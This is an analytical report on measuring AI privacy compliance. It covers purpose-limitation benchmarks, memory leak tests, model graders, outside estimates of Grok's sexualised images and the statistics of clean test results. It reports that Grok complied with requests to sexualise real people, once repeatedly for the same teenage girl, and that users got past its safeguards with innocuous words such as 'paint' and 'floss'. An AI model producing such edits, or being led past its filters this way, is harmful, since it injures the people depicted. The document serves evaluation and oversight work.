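| Brightens photos, always names places, restricts everything else | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Follows the purpose, but always names the balcony's location | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

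The fourth system ignores purposes completely. Its rates of violation and over-refusal are both moderate, so someone who saw only those two figures might think it was weighing purposes with mixed success.

A high sensitivity score can also be a bad sign, because the last two pairs vary only what the user says, and a system that believes every claim would score well on them. A provider can verify that a request comes through the charity's tool, but it can't check whom the summary of the hospital letter is really for. The score for such pairs therefore measures how the system responds to stated purposes.

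Four pairs are also far too few for a real test, because a system that gets three right could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

### Benchmarks based on legal cases

The early benchmark ConfAIde (2023) used invented situations and found that models often revealed information that should have stayed private in that context. Researchers have since looked for labels with legal authority. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,462 examples of processing prohibited by the GDPR, collected from case databases and enforcement trackers.

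Lawful processing rarely leads to a ruling, so the 675 permitted examples draw on companies' privacy policies. A company's account of its own practices is weak evidence that they are lawful. A model might also learn to tell permitted examples from prohibited ones by style, since enforcement cases read very differently from privacy policies.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy on the GDPR cases, at 92%, though a program that always answered "prohibited" would be right for 78% of the full collection. When the researchers told another model, DeepSeek R1, to plan its analysis step by step, its accuracy fell from 91% to 48%. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, so formatting may explain part of the drop.

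*PrivaCI-Bench* records purpose separately for each flow of information. In multiple-choice questions about such details, models averaged roughly 90% on the easy version and 60% on the hard one. But a model that can identify a purpose in a text may still fail to change its decision when the purpose changes.

For HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Li and colleagues reuse 214 court cases from GoldCoin, a 2024 benchmark. Judges decided these cases, so the labels have strong authority, but few of the disclosures were unlawful. The best model that Thornton and colleagues tested permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures it judged. With so few cases, its true failure rate could be between about 32% and 77%.

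*PrivaCI-Bench* and GoldCoin have a model judge someone else's conduct. A model could do this well and still disclose too much when it handles a file itself. *ContextLens* (2026) has models check GDPR cases rule by rule, including the general principles. Its 628 test labels only record whether each case was permitted or prohibited overall, so they can't show whether a model applied purpose limitation correctly.

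### Tests of agents, memory and images

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an upload. In one of its six scenarios, a car insurer's agent analyses dashcam footage that policyholders upload after accidents. The agent chooses settings for each tool, such as whether to detect faces, number plates or voices. For every request, the researchers listed the settings they considered unlawful, so a program can grade the agent's choices.

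Detecting faces counts as a violation when an employee asks for a summary of an accident, but not when the employee needs to check whether a claimant was in the car and the claimant has agreed to the use of facial data. Because both purpose and consent differ between the two cases, comparing them can't isolate the effect of purpose.

Across all six areas of law, seven models from 2025 acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of the runs that counted. Giving the best model the text of the relevant laws made little difference. These figures probably overstate the problem in some respects. The researchers told the dashcam agent to be as comprehensive as possible, which encourages it to collect too much. They also acknowledge that their lists omit some justifications the GDPR allows, such as legitimate interests. And they discarded runs in which the agent didn't use a required tool, so the results don't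 measure over-refusal.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) explicitly tests purpose limitation. It compares the purpose assigned to each step in an agent's log with the purposes declared for the data, and calls reuse under an undeclared purpose "purpose laundering". Because the method checks the whole log, it can account for earlier events, such as consent, that a filter for single messages would miss.

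Unlike the GDPR, the check doesn't allow new purposes that are compatible with the original one. But it is more lenient than the GDPR in relying on the purpose assigned to each step, which gives it the same weakness as purpose labels in databases.

Tests of memory vary the task while the stored facts stay the same. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, pairs invented user profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each fact is labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models wrongly shared up to 69% of the facts.

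*HEAMS* (2026) shows why a test of memory also needs to measure usefulness. It tested several memory systems on 729 tasks, and the table gives results for some of them in per cent.

| Memory system | Forbidden details leaked | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | 50.8 | 94.7 | 29.1 |
| Mem0 | 50.2 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
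| MilaMem | 35.3 | 74.9 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem, recalling only necessary facts | 16.7 | 70.1 | 46.0 |

On the combined measure in the last column, an assistant with no memory beat every memory system except the one that limited recall to necessary facts. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, also combines the two kinds of fault by counting a run as failed if the agents leak something inappropriate, expose information to the wrong user or fail to gather something they need.

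For photographs, Chen and colleagues measure both over-disclosure and under-disclosure of locations. But their test treats one level of detail as correct for each photo, regardless of who asks or why. *VETO* (2026), which is about protecting images from AI editing, uses generated source pictures instead of photos of real people. This is particularly useful for testing defamatory edits, which could harm a real person shown in a test photo. Two of its authors reviewed every picture and instruction and dropped any that either of them considered ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. That makes grading more reliable, but it may remove borderline requests in which purpose would matter most.

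None of these benchmarks changes only the purpose while keeping the upload and the request the same. *Let Them Down Easy!* did this for text questions, so the method is available. There is still no proper benchmark for purpose limitation itself, where a depicted person's original purpose restricts what a model does with an upload.

### Graders and regulators

A program can check whether an agent switched on face detection, but deciding whether a summary of a hospital letter discloses too much requires reading the summary. Researchers often give this job to another model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found that small models could meaningfully assess regulatory compliance on well-defined criteria. But their reliability depended on the judge, the criterion and the wording of the instructions, and a larger model was not always better. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests model judges on the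 appropriate use of personal details, warns against using its results to certify a judge for deployment. Testers should therefore have people grade a random sample of the answers and publish how often those grades differ from the model's.

In *Innovation opportunities*, part of its work on agents, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, invites practical methods for evaluating whether agents comply with data protection law. Ideally, these methods would cover both how an organisation has set up an agent and whether the actions the agent takes or recommends are lawful. *EU-Agent-Bench* covers only the lawfulness of the actions. The ICO's invitation doesn't set a pass mark or specify who should write the labels.

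A regulator should also avoid publishing a single score for each model. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting the contents of prompts and found that more than three-quarters proposed methods for every kind of use. They recommend evaluating such tools in specific contexts. Compliance with purpose limitation should be evaluated the same way, because a model could score well on average across recruitment, health and photo editing but fail badly at recruitment.

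### Counting Grok's images from outside

Benchmarks use prepared cases, but outsiders have also measured a system in real use. Grok's account on X replied to image requests in public, so researchers could collect the results. For the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud gathered 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, without selecting by content (*Grok Unleashed*, 2026). A Google model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, a sample that can confirm such a share only to within about ten percentage points, and made no claims beyond the images collected. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share had fallen below 10% by mid-January.

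The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, it identified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimates for all the images as 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

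Such exact figures suggest more certainty than a sample can provide. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the 95% margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, so the first estimate ranges from about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images and could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

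These ranges account only for sampling error, and the choice of definition matters far more. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate count by The New York Times. The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The CCDH also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The gap between the newspaper's 41% and the CCDH's 65% is about 36 times the CCDH's margin of error.

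In a third count, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The CCDH's estimate works out to an average of about 11,400 an hour. All three counts indicate that the problem was enormous, but none gives a precise total.

They also don't measure violations of data protection law. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate combines altered photos of real people with images generated entirely from text. SpaceDaily adds that the CCDH's report did not say how many of the people pictured had withheld consent. The estimate would count a bikini picture that someone requested of themselves the same way as one made without the person's consent.

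When a category is rare, false positives can outnumber the true cases. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would produce 100 flags in a sample of 20,000, even if no image belonged to the category. In the AI Forensics sample, the Google model classified about 400 images as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

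All the estimates of totals depend on Grok's public posts. AI Forensics found much more explicit material in the standalone app and website, where conversations are normally private, but it could not estimate how common it was. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable method for counting harmful or non-consensual deepfakes there.

Consent is hard to establish, but that doesn't explain the lack of any estimate. xAI has access to its own outputs, so it could have used much the same method as the CCDH and had people check the results. A random sample of only 5,000 images would be enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 1.4 percentage points.

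Outsiders can't always fill this gap, even for public posts. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised AI images on the platform.

### What a clean test result shows

After such an episode, a provider might run 3,000 test requests and report that the system failed none of them. That result doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

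(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 3,000, the bound p is about 0.1%, so the system could still fail up to about 1,000 times in a million requests. The table gives this bound for other results.

| Tests | Failures found | Upper bound on the rate | Possible failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100 |

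At the volume that the CCDH recorded, a rate of 0.1% would have meant about 4,600 failures in 11 days.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Running ten prompts 300 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only ten situations. Lichkovski and colleagues tried every request ten times. For one model, the margin of error was 3.2 points if every trial counted as independent, and 8.2 once they allowed for the repetition, which is equivalent to having about a sixth as many independent results as trials. If the same applied to 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.65%.

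If 3% of real requests are abusive, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 90 of them. A system that handles all 90 correctly could still fail on more than 3% of abusive requests. It is better to test harmless and abusive requests separately, with thousands of each, and weight the results by how common each kind is in real use.

Users also change their prompts once they learn what works. xAI and X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that people had got around Grok's safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A November test that used only plain requests to undress someone would have missed this, so a clean result would have been weak evidence of compliance in December.

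### Evidence from the provider

AI Forensics disputes the companies' account and says simple, direct prompts were enough. An auditor with access to the logs could settle the disagreement by randomly sampling the successful requests and counting how many used disguised wording. The logs would need to link each request to the uploaded file, the output, the filter's decision and the model version.

The auditor should sample answered requests to find violations, and refused requests to find legitimate ones that the system wrongly refused. A provider that reviews only the requests its filter flagged will miss any abuse the filter didn't recognise.

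Filter statistics should be reported with the total number of requests. X's claim to have roughly halved violations, for example, is hard to interpret because limiting @Grok's image generation to paying users had also greatly reduced the number of images. If requests fell by three-quarters while violations fell by half, a request would be twice as likely as before to end in a violation.

Impact assessments show which risks a company foresaw and when. An auditor can compare them with the logs to see whether a risk rated "low" stayed low. The yearly independent audits that Canada's regulator recommended would need all these records, but collecting them intrudes on privacy, because a complete log would contain the colleague's holiday photo, every deepfake that users made from it and the names they typed.

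A company that sends patient records, staff messages or legal files to a cloud service for evaluation is processing personal data, and *LLM-FACETS* (2026) notes that the GDPR requires a formal agreement with that service. *Who judges the judges?* describes an alternative that runs entirely on the company's own computers.

A provider could limit the harm to privacy by keeping a random sample of one request in a thousand for a few weeks. Once people have graded the sample, the provider could delete the files and keep only the grades. This would be enough to estimate how often common failures occur, but the sample might miss rare ones, and a later auditor could not check the grading. Testing with synthetic photos can cover some rare cases without exposing anyone, but it can't show what users actually do.

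Investigations can also require a company to keep more data. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order protects evidence that victims may need, but it can prolong the storage of their pictures. The ICO has asked for research into how much personal information governing AI agents requires.

### Average rates and individual rights

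A provider may show that its system fails in only 0.1% of requests. But data protection law gives rights to individuals, so a low failure rate doesn't excuse a failure that affects, for example, a colleague in an uploaded photo. The ICO says that agents must never take actions that break the law, and no finite test can prove that a system meets that standard.

Failures also aren't spread evenly across people. If each attempt to misuse a photo has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, a person whom strangers target 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one deepfake. In the AI Forensics sample, several users altered pictures of the same teenage girl in sexual or degrading ways, and Grok complied each time. Those edits barely affect the average for 20,000 images.

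Small leak risks also add up when an assistant keeps facts in memory across tasks. In *It Takes Two*, an untrained model leaked 26% of facts over 48 tasks. If the risk were the same for every task, a leak rate of about 0.6% per task would produce that total.

Providers could therefore also report the share of depicted people who suffered at least one failure. For public edits on X, they could estimate this share by grouping the results by original post. On a private service, they would have to recognise the same face across different users' uploads, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

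Checking individual cases is more practical for agents that work in separate steps. An insurer could use the method in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* to examine the log of one claim and tell the customer whether the agent had used their file for marketing.

An average is still good evidence of whether a provider has designed its service well, but it isn't enough to resolve a complaint about a particular image. The colleague needs the record of the request involving that image, and a provider that keeps only a small random sample of its records has probably deleted it.
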